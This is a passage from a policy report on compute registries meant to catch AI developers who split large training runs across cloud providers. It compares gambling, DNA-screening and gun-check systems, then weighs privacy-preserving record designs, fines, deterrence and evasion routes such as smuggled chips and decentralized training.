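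The files covered 5.3 million players by November 30, 2023, with more than 850,000 active on an average day. A registry of a few thousand computing customers would be easy to run by comparison. In July 2026, SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026) reported that the GGL was going ahead with the system's next phase.

#### No verdict yet

The German states concluded in January 2024 that it was too early to judge the deposit limit. People with a gambling addiction usually take years to seek help, so counseling centers' cases could not yet reflect the new rules. The GGL has commissioned the University of Bremen to study how well the treaty protects online players, and the states must publish a full evaluation by December 31, 2026. The states' expert advisory board regretted that nobody had planned research on the treaty from the start. A computing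 authority could avoid this mistake by collecting data on providers and large orders before registration becomes compulsory.

The advisory board also thought the limit might be too high. It cited research finding that people with gambling disorders deposit much less than €1,000 a month on average. Companies can raise the limit to €10,000 or even €30,000 for players who can afford it, and the board objected to basing that decision on a credit score alone. A central file that adds up deposits perfectly can still miss most of the harm if the harm occurs below the threshold, and a usage registry for powerful models would have the same weakness.

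### How much play is unlicensed

The limit doesn't apply at unlicensed sites, many of which are based abroad. Estimates of their share of the market range from 2 percent to almost half, largely because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Unlicensed share |
|---|---|---|
| Länder, for 2022 | Revenue from all gambling, including arcades and lotteries | 6 percent |
| Länder, for November 2023 | Revenue from all gambling | 2 to 4 percent |
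| GGL study, for 2024 | The online market by volume | 23 percent |
| Study cited by the online casino industry, from 2023 | Use of gambling sites by a panel of about 25,000 people | 49 percent |

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Milliarden am Fiskus vorbei* reports the last two figures. The GGL published its study in March 2026, and the industry association called its numbers too conservative. Both have an interest in the figures, since low ones suggest that the GGL is doing its job and high ones support the industry's case for looser rules.

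The choice of market makes a large difference. The Länder put unlicensed revenue at €815 million in 2022, which is 6 percent of a €13.3 billion market that consists mostly of slot machines in arcades, lottery tickets and other offline gambling. Licensed online gambling brought in only about €1.7 billion. Measured against online gambling alone, the unlicensed share was:

0.815 ÷ (0.815 + 1.7) ≈ 32 percent

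Even this is a poor measure of how many players left to avoid the rules. In 2022, many slot and poker companies were still waiting for licenses, so their revenue counted as unlicensed for part of the year. A large illegal online market also existed before the limit, which was one of the states' reasons for legalizing these games.

The deposit limit is one of several reasons to use an unlicensed site. Germany taxes each stake on an online slot machine at 5.3 percent. Some foreign sites advertise that they return about 96 percent of stakes to players. A licensed company that matched this would owe more in tax than the roughly 4 percent it kept. Licensed slots also have a five-second delay between spins. None of these estimates separates the effect of the deposit limit from the effects of tax and slower games, so they can't show how much displacement the limit caused.

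German authorities have tried to make unlicensed gambling sites harder to reach. *Germany's GGL Marks Five Years With 287 Prohibition Cases a Year* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the GGL supervises 129 licensed companies and had made 1,843 illegal sites unreachable from Germany by the end of 2025. Internet providers have had to block unlicensed sites since May 2026, according to *Bund und Länder prüfen Werberegeln für Online‑Glücksspiel* (nex24, 2026). That same month, the federal government's commissioner for drugs and addiction still described enforcement against illegal gambling as a massive problem.

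Displacement should be harder for large computing customers. An unlicensed gambling company needs little more than a website and a way to take payments, and the Länder counted 207 such companies in 2022. To host one share of the four-provider run, a provider needs 16,000 advanced chips, which it has to buy from a few manufacturers. Governments can restrict those sales, as the United States does through export controls. Displacement gets easier as the shares get smaller, because more companies can host them.

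### DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous organism, but they generally check each order separately. If a customer divides an order among several suppliers, each may see only a harmless part. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a policy group's advice to the White House science office, identifies such split orders as a gap in screening.

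US rules on screening have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary government guidance in 2010 to a requirement under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also introduced reporting for large AI training runs. The requirement was a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Researchers with this funding could buy synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, but privately funded buyers had no such duty.

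The Center for Health Security, a research center at Johns Hopkins University, describes a provision of the framework that was due to apply from October 2026. Suppliers were to check whether pieces that one customer had bought, in a single large order or several orders over time, could be combined into a sequence of concern. This would have resembled a bank's duty to add up a customer's cash, but over a longer period. A supplier could check only the orders it knew about, so the provision would not by itself have covered a customer who used several suppliers.

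In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, the government still said on its page about the framework that it would post an update when the new version was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* calls the future of screening uncertain. Like the AI reporting requirement, the screening requirement rested on an executive order and did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether it worked.

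Several proposals would go further. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, which favors mandatory screening, finds that recent bills, executive actions and industry standards agree on several points. They would have suppliers share information to detect orders split among them, and would verify that suppliers screen. The author wants the rules to cover the whole market, including buyers without federal funding.

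Shared records would be harder to design for DNA than for computing. A shared system could add up amounts of computing without any information about the model, but two harmless pieces of DNA are dangerous only if they fit together in a particular way. The system would therefore have to compare the sequences themselves, which customers often regard as trade secrets. It would also have to protect its contents, since a list of dangerous sequences could help someone who intends harm.

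### The systems compared

The next table compares these four systems with the prescription and pseudoephedrine registries. Germany's deposit file and the pseudoephedrine registry come closest to what a computing registry would do, since both add up a person's activity across sellers and can stop it at a limit. Good evidence that splitting fell exists only for the prescription registries, and it comes mainly from states that required doctors to check the records.

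| System | Adds up activity across sellers? | Mandatory? | Uncovered alternative | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | No, but investigators can search reports from all institutions | Yes | Smaller amounts at other banks or on other days | Agencies opened 5.4 percent of ten years' reports through the main portal |
| US multiple handgun sale reports | No | Yes | Other dealers and private sales | Effect on splitting unknown |
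| German deposit limit | Yes, across licensed companies | Yes | Unlicensed sites | Effect on harm unknown; 23 to 49 percent of online gambling estimated to be unlicensed |
| US DNA order screening | No | Only for buyers with federal research funding, under rules now being replaced | Other suppliers and privately funded purchases | Effect on splitting unknown |
| US prescription registries | Yes within a state, with some sharing between states | Doctors must check in some states | Other states and illegal drugs | 8 percent fall in patients with five or more prescribers where checks were compulsory |
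| US pseudoephedrine registry | Yes, across participating states | Yes in those states | Recruited buyers, false identities and imported methamphetamine | No fall in laboratory incidents |

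## Keeping sensitive records safe and usable

To add up a customer's use across providers, somebody has to combine records that competing companies normally keep from one another. The combined records would help an authority find a split run, but they would also attract thieves and rivals, and officials might use them for purposes lawmakers never intended.

### What the records reveal

In the four-provider example, each entry would name the developer and show that it had rented 16,000 H100s for 90 days, along with the start date. A rival who saw all four entries could work out the size and approximate cost of the run and guess when the developer would release its next model. Each provider would learn how much its customer was buying from competitors and could use that in the next price negotiation. The location might be the most useful detail to a thief, because the sites that host the training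 also hold copies of the model's parameters.

Leaving out the customer's code and data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Heim and colleagues warn that some technical measurements could still expose details of a customer's data.

Records of model users are more personal. A list of people with access to a model's advanced biological abilities, and their approved purposes, would show competitors what a drug company was working on and show a hostile government which scientists to target.

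### Four ways to answer one question

In the example, the customer has passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in total, but no single provider can tell an official this.

With a central database, every provider sends its entries to the authority, which adds them up, much as Germany's central file adds up gambling deposits. Officials can also look for connections nobody has reported, such as four customers with different names whose jobs began on the same day. But an intruder who broke into the database could copy every provider's entries at once.

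A hub leaves the records with the providers. An official enters a customer's name, the hub asks each provider about that customer, and the official gets the sum of the replies. FinCEN's requests to banks under its 314(a) program work in a similar way. However, a provider asked about a company it doesn't serve can guess that the company is buying computing elsewhere. The hub also can't give a complete total until the slowest provider replies. If each of ten providers has an independent 95 percent chance of answering within a day, all ten will do so only about 60 percent of the time. In the example, the total would stay above the threshold with one reply missing, but not with two.

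In the third design, providers replace each customer's tax number with a code before sending amounts to a central record. The formula they use always gives the same code for the same number, so the four shares arrive under one code and the authority can add them up without knowing whose they are. The prescription data that McDonald and Carlson used had been linked in much this way.

The formula that turns tax numbers into codes needs a secret key. US company tax numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion. Without a key, a thief could run them all through the formula within minutes and compare the results with the stolen codes. Even with a key, the largest customers would be easy to recognize, because few companies rent 64,000 chips at once. A typing error in a tax number produces an unrelated code, so two entries for the same company would no longer match.

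#### A yes or no without the figures

The fourth design gives the official only a yes-or-no answer. It uses secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their figures. Unlike the private set intersection that Egan and Heim suggested, it can add up what one customer bought.

In units of 10^25 FLOP, each provider's figure is 5 and the threshold is 10. Two independent organizations each run a server. Each provider sends the first server a random number from 0 to 99, and sends the second whatever number from 0 to 99 makes the pair's sum end in 05. The servers add up what they receive and keep only the last two digits:

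| Provider | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 32 |
| B | 18 | 87 |
| C | 41 | 64 |
| D | 96 | 9 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 28 | 92 |

Neither server can work out any provider's figure from the numbers it holds. Adding the two servers' sums, 28 and 92, would give 120, whose last two digits, 20, represent the customer's total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The organizations don't add the sums, because that would reveal the exact total. Instead, they run a calculation that reveals only whether the total is higher than 10, which represents 10^26 FLOP. If the two organizations colluded, they could recover every provider's figure.

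Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal too much if an official can choose the threshold. By asking whether the total exceeds 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, the official could narrow it down to about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. The software should fix the threshold and limit repeated queries. It can't check whether a provider entered the right figure, so providers would have to keep their original records for inspection.

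#### The trade-off

| Design | Splitting it can detect | What a breach exposes | Delay and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | One customer at several providers, plus related names and similar jobs | Every entry | Fast if entries are current; loose name matching creates false links |
| Hub | A customer an official asks about by name or number | Past questions and answers, or more if the intruder can send queries | Waits for every provider; missing replies make the total too low |
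| Coded identifiers | One identifier at several providers, plus similar jobs if entries describe them | Amounts and dates, plus identities if the thief has the key or recognizes the customer | Fast; mistyped identifiers break links |
| Cryptographic matching | One identifier at several providers | Very little from one server, but every figure from both | Slow to set up; false or mistyped entries are hard to notice |

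The designs that reveal the least information are the worst at finding a customer who uses several names. If the developer rented through four companies, cryptographic matching would not link them unless providers also entered identifiers for the people who controlled the companies.

Coded identifiers are probably the best compromise for a registry of computing customers. A separate body could hold the key and reveal a name only when the total use under one code passed the threshold or several codes had suspiciously similar jobs. This would give the largest developers little privacy, but it would better protect smaller customers, who are more numerous and harder to recognize.

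### Breaches of French government files

France's national file of bank accounts, FICOBA, lists every account at a French bank. The Record's *Attackers breach France’s national bank account database* reports that it covers more than 300 million accounts and holds data on more than 80 million people. The tax authority, DGFiP, runs the file, and customs and law enforcement agencies also use it.

An intruder illegally searched France's national bank account file between January 28 and February 13, 2026, according to DGFiP's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires FICOBA* (2026). The intruder used the login details of an official outside the tax authority, according to a minister's reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The file contains account numbers, names, addresses and some tax numbers. A government spokesperson told The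 Record that the breach may have affected 1.2 million accounts, about 0.4 percent of the total.

An intruder needed only one stolen login to get into the file because it had users in many agencies. But the file did not contain balances or transactions, so the intruder could not see how much money anyone had. A computing registry could limit the damage from a breach in the same way, by keeping a central index of which providers each customer uses and leaving the usage amounts with the providers. A hub could then query only the providers a customer uses.

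Other French files have also been breached. In a question also published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament describes a later breach at DGFiP that exposed data on several hundred thousand people and businesses. Another question to the Assemblée nationale mentions a December 2025 intrusion into two police files. One of these files listed 17 million people, but that is not the number affected.

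### Deleting the records of approved gun buyers

Licensed gun dealers in the United States generally have to check a buyer through the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) before a sale. Because checks from different dealers go through the same system, the FBI could in principle use it to notice that one person had bought guns from four dealers in a week, but US law prioritizes privacy.

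Since July 2004, the FBI has had to destroy an approved gun buyer's identifying information within 24 hours of telling the dealer that the sale may proceed. The rule (Federal Register, 2004) lets it keep the dealer's number for up to 90 days, and the transaction number and date indefinitely. The FBI also keeps records of denied sales indefinitely, which helps it notice when a dealer resubmits a refused buyer under a slightly different name. Dealers' own sales records don't go into a central federal database either, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws.

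The FBI can't detect split purchases partly because it deletes records early and partly because of limits on how it can use them. Before 2004, it could keep records of approved sales for 90 days, but the Justice Department did not allow it to use them to track lawful buyers. The Department read federal law as banning any use of the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) to create a register of lawful gun purchases, though it acknowledged that tracking buyers "could potentially identify purchase patterns suggesting possible cases of gun trafficking".

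Limits on use can weaken under pressure. According to GAO's *Gun Control* (2002), the FBI wanted to search the records for people already barred from buying guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Justice Department lawyers approved this as an audit of the system, although they recognized that its more immediate purpose was to help the terrorism investigation. The Department told the FBI to stop searching the records for investigations while it reviewed the lawyers' opinion, then in late December allowed searches for known prohibited buyers as audits. Deleting the records protects buyers from such changes of interpretation because it leaves nothing to search.

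GAO also measured how much deleting records early would hinder gun recoveries. In the six months from July 2001, the FBI used stored records to start 235 attempts to recover guns from buyers it should not have approved. It took an average of 34 days to discover the mistake and found it within a day in only seven cases. GAO concluded that the FBI could not have started the other 228 attempts, or 97 percent, if it had deleted the records the next day.

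These cases involved buyers who were not allowed to own guns, so they don't show how many split purchases the FBI missed. The 2004 rule also reduced the loss. The FBI can use the dealer's number to trace a sale for up to 90 days, and the dealer must keep the buyer's form for 20 years. GAO had warned that keeping the dealer's number might be only a partial solution.

Deletion also makes the system more expensive to run. The FBI planned to expand its audit team from nine people to 19 because auditors would have to review decisions within hours instead of months. The FBI also told dealers in a bulletin that they could no longer cite a buyer's earlier approval to speed up a delayed check.

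Somebody also has to make sure that records are deleted. The FBI had to change its backups, which held ten days of complete data. According to GunsAmerica, a firearms website, GAO later found that ATF had kept records it should have destroyed, including records of multiple sales.

### Objections and safeguards

The i2Coalition also raised privacy and trade-secret objections to the Commerce Department's proposed identity checks. Providers would have to store sensitive personal and commercial information for years, even after a customer closed its account, and companies' ownership details are commercially valuable. The coalition expected some users to give false information and warned that people living under repressive governments have good reasons to hide their identities.

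A high threshold would spare most honest customers. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could keep the details and report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Neither measure would reveal the run in the four-provider example, because every share is below the threshold and no provider has grounds for suspicion. To find the run, a registry needs some information about customers who have done nothing unusual, so the better safeguard is to collect very little about them.

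#### How long to keep entries

Short retention also has a limit. If a run proceeds at a steady pace, the registry must keep entries for at least:

length of run × threshold ÷ total compute

The 90-day run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would reach the threshold after 45 days. A registry that deleted entries after 30 days would never hold more than about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP of the run at once, so its total would never exceed the threshold. If the developer spread the same run over 18 months, the registry would need to keep entries for nine months. It could keep only the daily amounts for that long and delete other details sooner. The retention period would also need to cover the time that providers take to report and officials take to investigate.

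#### Who can look

Logging every search discourages officials from looking up customers out of curiosity, but only if somebody reads the log. In the FICOBA breach, a log would have shown the intruder's searches as those of an official with a valid login, but the number of records should have stood out. The intruder may have seen 1.2 million accounts in 17 days, or about 70,000 a day, far more than one official is likely to need.

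A limit of 100 searches a day would have allowed only 1,700 in that time. The same limit would do little to protect a registry of 2,000 computing customers, because an intruder could look up every one in 20 days. A small registry therefore needs a much lower limit, and perhaps a second official's approval for each search.

The gun-check system can detect misuse without keeping buyers' names. ATF inspectors can compare the number of checks a dealer requested with the number of sale forms the dealer kept. More checks than forms may mean the dealer was looking people up for some other reason, and fewer may mean it skipped checks. A computing authority could likewise compare each provider's number of searches with its number of large orders.

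### Data protection and national borders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people. It would cover the names of a company's owners and most records of individual model users, but usually not the company's total computing use. Replacing a name with a code doesn't by itself avoid the GDPR, because anyone with the key can still identify the person.

Companies also need a legal basis for each use of personal data. A provider that collected a customer's details for billing can't pass them to a registry on that basis alone. European banks carry out identity checks under money-laundering laws, so the view, reported by Goemans and colleagues, that know-your-customer checks at cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules seems too strong as a general claim. An EU or national law could give a computing registry a similar legal basis. A US law could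 not provide that basis on its own, which is a problem for US providers with European customers.

Suppose two of the four providers report to a US registry and the other two to an EU registry. Neither registry then shows a total above the threshold, so the authorities can find the split only by exchanging information.

Heim and colleagues note that Europe's top court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Customers also have reason to worry about how governments use the data they can access. In 2022, the US government used a foreign surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to.

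Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report foreign customers to the government of the country where the customer is based, if that government is an ally and shares some information with the United States. If all providers did this, the four shares would end up in the same national registry and most personal data would stay in the customer's own country. A developer could still split its use among subsidiaries in different countries, and its own government might not want to report it.

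Governments that don't trust each other are unlikely to share customer records. They might accept a cryptographic calculation that revealed to both sides only whether a customer's combined total had passed the threshold. They would first have to agree on how to identify customers, and each would have to believe that the other was entering true figures.

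## Judging whether the registry deters

A registry could add up every customer's use correctly and still change nobody's behavior. Whether it deters splitting depends on what a developer expects to gain and lose by it. The economist Gary Becker proposed analyzing crime this way in 1968, and his approach gives a simple test. Splitting pays if:

gain from avoiding registration > added cost of splitting + (chance of detection × penalty)

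The gain from evading registration depends mostly on what registration leads to. If it leads only to a form and a yearly update, an honest developer gains little by avoiding it, so a small penalty is enough to deter evasion. A developer that expects registration to bring an export ban or a police inquiry may gain the full value of its model by evading.

At Erben and colleagues' rate, the run in the four-provider example costs about $140 million. Suppose splitting adds 5 percent to that, or $7 million, for extra contracts and slower training. If the chance of detection is 18.5 percent and the penalty is $3 million, the right-hand side comes to:

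$7 million + (0.185 × $3 million) ≈ $7.6 million

Nearly all of the expected cost of evasion is the added cost of splitting the run. A developer that valued staying unregistered at $10 million would split the run, and abolishing the fine would hardly affect its decision.

### How likely exposure is

The 18.5 percent assumes that the developer rents under four identities and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure:

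chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^4 ≈ 18.5 percent

A fast run would need 25 identities to stay under the throughput limit, which raises the chance of detection to 72 percent. Any rule that forces an evader to use more identities therefore seems to raise that chance quickly, even if each check is weak.

The real chance of getting caught could be much lower, because the same evader created all the identities. If one set of false papers satisfies a provider, similar papers will probably satisfy the next. In the extreme case, where all the identities pass or fail together, the chance stays at 5 percent whether the evader uses one identity or 25.

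Evaders also differ in skill. Suppose half are careless, with a 9.9 percent chance of exposure for each identity, and half are careful, with a 0.1 percent chance. The average chance per identity is still 5 percent. But with 25 identities each, the careless evaders have a 93 percent chance of exposure and the careful ones about 2 percent, so the average across evaders is 48 percent instead of 72.

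The chance of detection could also be higher than the formula gives, because each new identity can expose the others. Four identities make six pairs, and any pair may share a director, a bank account or a suspiciously similar job. If each pair has a 2 percent chance of revealing the scheme, the chance of detection with four identities rises from 18.5 to about 28 percent. Twenty-five identities make 300 pairs, and detection becomes almost certain. These links are found only if somebody compares the accounts, so a central registry is valuable largely because it makes that comparison possible.

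A provider can also spot a false name without detecting the run. It may just close the account, which the developer can then replace. The penalty applies only if the provider tells the authority and the authority uses that report to find the other accounts.

### What the fines amount to

The next table compares maximum penalties with the $140 million run.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of the run's cost |
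|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.7 percent |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.7 percent, then 2.1 percent |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10 percent of the cost of computing, then 30 percent | 10 percent, then 30 percent |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | More than 600 percent for a company with a turnover of $30 billion |

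SB 53's penalty clause, California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025), covers large developers that fail to publish or send required documents, make prohibited false statements, fail to report incidents or break their own safety frameworks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million. They also dropped the earlier bill's approach, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as tying fines to the cost of computing. Unlike a fine tied to that cost, a fixed maximum shrinks relative to the cost of a training run as developers train larger models.

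New York's fines are similar. According to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which carries the governor's announcement, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may also act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how. On November 17, 2026, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, which may matter more than the size of the fine if it makes a case more likely.

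Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $1.8 million an hour. New York's highest fine equals less than two hours of that spending. The same article puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March 2026. If a company's turnover for a full year reached that level, the EU could fine it up to $900 million.

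The EU fine is the only one in the table that could outweigh a large gain. At an 18.5 percent chance of detection, a $900 million fine is an expected loss of about $167 million, more than the run costs. But the fine depends on turnover, and a company set up for one secret run may have none. Its maximum fine would then be €15 million, which it could pay only if it still had that much when the Commission found it.

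New York has a similar gap. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can train. A startup could spend $140 million of its investors' money on a run above 10^26 FLOP without having to register, although it would still have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model and report serious incidents.

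Low maximum fines may be enough to deter the companies that these laws mainly cover, but they are least suited to deterring a developer with something serious to hide. A company with billions in revenue, thousands of employees and hopes of government contracts would gain little by hiding from a register and would risk its reputation.

### Certainty and severity

In the test, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but people seem to respond more to the chance of detection. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long sentences appeared to add little deterrence.

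Much of that evidence concerns individuals and street crime, and a company with lawyers may weigh its expected losses more deliberately. Tax research offers a closer comparison to registration. In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported on an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They found that evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more of this self-reported income, and a letter saying an audit was certain had a larger effect than one giving a 50% chance.

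Reports from providers could discourage developers from understating their computing, much as reports from employers discourage workers from understating their wages. A developer that knows the authority already has its invoices has little reason to understate its total. However, Danish employers report income under a personal number, and each taxpayer has only one, whereas a developer can form as many companies as it likes. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that provider reports would work for customers who use their real names, but much weaker evidence that they would work for customers who don't.

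### When losing service matters more

Providers can cut off service during a training run, whereas a fine comes afterward. If the authority finds the split halfway through and all four providers stop service, the developer loses about $70 million of computing and also pays the $3 million fine. This raises the expected loss from detection from about $0.6 million to $13.5 million, though the developer might reduce the loss by saving its partly trained model and continuing elsewhere. If the authority finds the split a week after training ends, the developer pays only the fine, so quick detection can deter more than a higher fine.

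A ban on the finished model could cost a developer even more. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, including at least removal from the register. Customers could ask developers for proof of registration, which means many people besides the authority would be checking. The ban would be severe for a company that sells its model to businesses but would barely affect one that uses its model only internally.

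Providers respond to a different threat, the loss of their chip supply. A provider that earns $35 million from one share of the run can afford a $3 million fine, but not a long period without new chips. The November 2026 export rule uses this threat. Data centers already serving restricted companies on a large scale must get a license in time or "face future export restrictions," according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster.

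Nvidia has reportedly made a similar threat on its own. It told cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their business must come from outside China, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Sales staff conveyed the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, later reported that Nvidia would refuse to sell to buyers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, and had warned buyers they could be prosecuted if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

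The reports differ on whether the limit counts chips, revenue or services, but a provider could meet any of these by finding more customers elsewhere without renting less to Chinese ones. A Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would hurt its business, so the threat is at least credible to the companies it targets. It may become less credible if providers can buy from several chipmakers, because they would have less to fear from any one of them. NDTV Profit also cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39 percent, from more than 80 percent in 2023 to 2025. A government's export restrictions, however, could cover all the chipmakers.

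Criminal liability matters most where fines don't deter, either because the company can easily pay them or because it is a shell with no assets. A prison sentence falls on the people who made the decision, and they can't pass it on to shareholders. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says that US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. If the charges are true, the prospect of prison did not deter a very large operation, though nobody can count the people it did deter.

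A drafter could reserve prison for false statements and false identities, which are easier to prove than a user's reason for splitting use across providers, and punish other violations with loss of service.

### Where the computing could move

A developer that finds splitting too risky may look for a route outside the registry. The registry then deters evasion only if every route is too expensive or risky to justify the gain, so its effect is limited by the most attractive route it leaves open.

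#### Owned chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration should make a registry easier to run, since a few companies hold most of the records. But the owner of a chip is often not its user, and whether a registry of rentals covers a developer depends on which one the developer is:

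| Developer | Estimated computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Mostly rented or owned? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |
| Google | 4 to 5 million for the whole company | Owned; about half serves its cloud business |
| Meta | 2.3 million for the whole company | Owned, with new rentals from late 2025 |

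Epoch AI's figures, which it calls more tentative than its usual data, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing in operation and rented nearly all of what they used. A registry that covered only rentals would include these two companies but miss most of the training at Google and Meta, unless it treated each of those companies as its own customer, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

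The division between AI developers and compute providers is also shifting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Meanwhile xAI, itself a developer, has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. A registry that fixed its list of providers in 2025 would have left out this deal, one of the largest rentals of 2026.

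The remaining 29 percent of the world's AI computing belongs to everyone else. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so 29 percent is about 5.8 million, or about 90 times what the four-provider run needs. Most of those chips are busy, scattered or owned by companies that would ask what the run was for. Still, there are enough of them to weaken the assumption that a developer would have to use one of the largest companies for an unregistered run.

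#### Providers abroad and smuggled chips

Export controls have already pushed computing across borders. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of advanced American chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could apparently rent those chips lawfully, so they had little reason to smuggle them. Computing seems to have moved first by the route with the least legal risk.

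Nvidia's accounts show the same movement, with the share of revenue billed to Singapore addresses rising from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began, according to the JPMorgan report that NDTV Profit cites. However, a billing address is a poor guide to where a chip ends up, and Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

Governments can track chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. It also reports an announcement by Malaysia's trade minister that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those figures would help an authority estimate how much computing a site could supply, even if the site reported no customers.

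The price of smuggled chips is an unusually direct measure of what evasion costs. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* says that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, but that one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. The controls therefore raised the price almost fivefold, and a buyer still paid it. One sale is thin evidence, and the price also reflects scarcity. But if a developer will pay almost five times the normal price for chips, a registry that adds 5 percent to the cost of a run by making the developer split it will not deter them.

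#### Scattered hardware

Developers could also train on machines that belong to many different people. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge. Distributed training still has a customer whom providers can identify, but a fully decentralized network has no single customer to register and can replace any machine that drops out. No project had achieved full decentralization when they wrote in 2025, though startups working in the area had raised an estimated $145 million.

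Volunteer hardware does not yet supply enough computation for a frontier run. The largest precedent, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, used about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. Ninety days at that rate comes to 7.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a twelfth of 10^26, and Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure would not carry over directly to AI. Volunteer hardware could matter sooner for a registry with a threshold near 2 × 10^24. It could also matter sooner for the later stages of training, which Kryś and colleagues consider well suited to scattered machines.

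The largest developers will probably keep their lead, since a company with a large cluster can also adopt any improvement in decentralized training. Decentralized training is therefore a bigger problem for a registry meant to find every dangerous model than for one meant to track the most advanced models.

### The case for registration

Supporters of registration argue first that it would show governments what AI companies are developing. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments knew only what these companies chose to disclose, and that decisions of such public importance should not rest on information held only by private companies. Their proposed registry would receive confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, data and known abilities. The argument is strong for the leading developers, which will mostly comply. New York's register will test it with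 companies from 2027.

Hadfield and colleagues concede that most compliance will come from people who mean no harm, but argue that once honest developers have registered, those who have not will stand out and merit closer attention. However, a developer's absence from the register is only informative to someone who knows the developer exists, and in the four-provider example nobody does. Registration can distinguish honest developers from evasive ones only if the authority has an independent source, such as provider records, to compare with the register.

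A second argument is early warning, which depends on when the duty begins. McKernon and colleagues, a group that includes Hadfield, would start it just before release, by which time somebody could already have stolen the model or used it internally. A registry that recorded large orders before the chips started running would give about three months' warning of the run in the example. Early warning is therefore a better argument for provider records, or for a duty like the EU's that can begin before a run reaches the threshold, than for a model registry.

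Registration also makes prosecution simpler. To punish a failure to register, a court needs the size of the run and proof that the developer made no entry, whereas punishing a developer for a dangerous model may require it to decide what the model can do and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Prosecutors can also compare a registered developer's signed statements with invoices. But a foreign developer with no local staff or property could ignore the case unless it needed local customers or chips.

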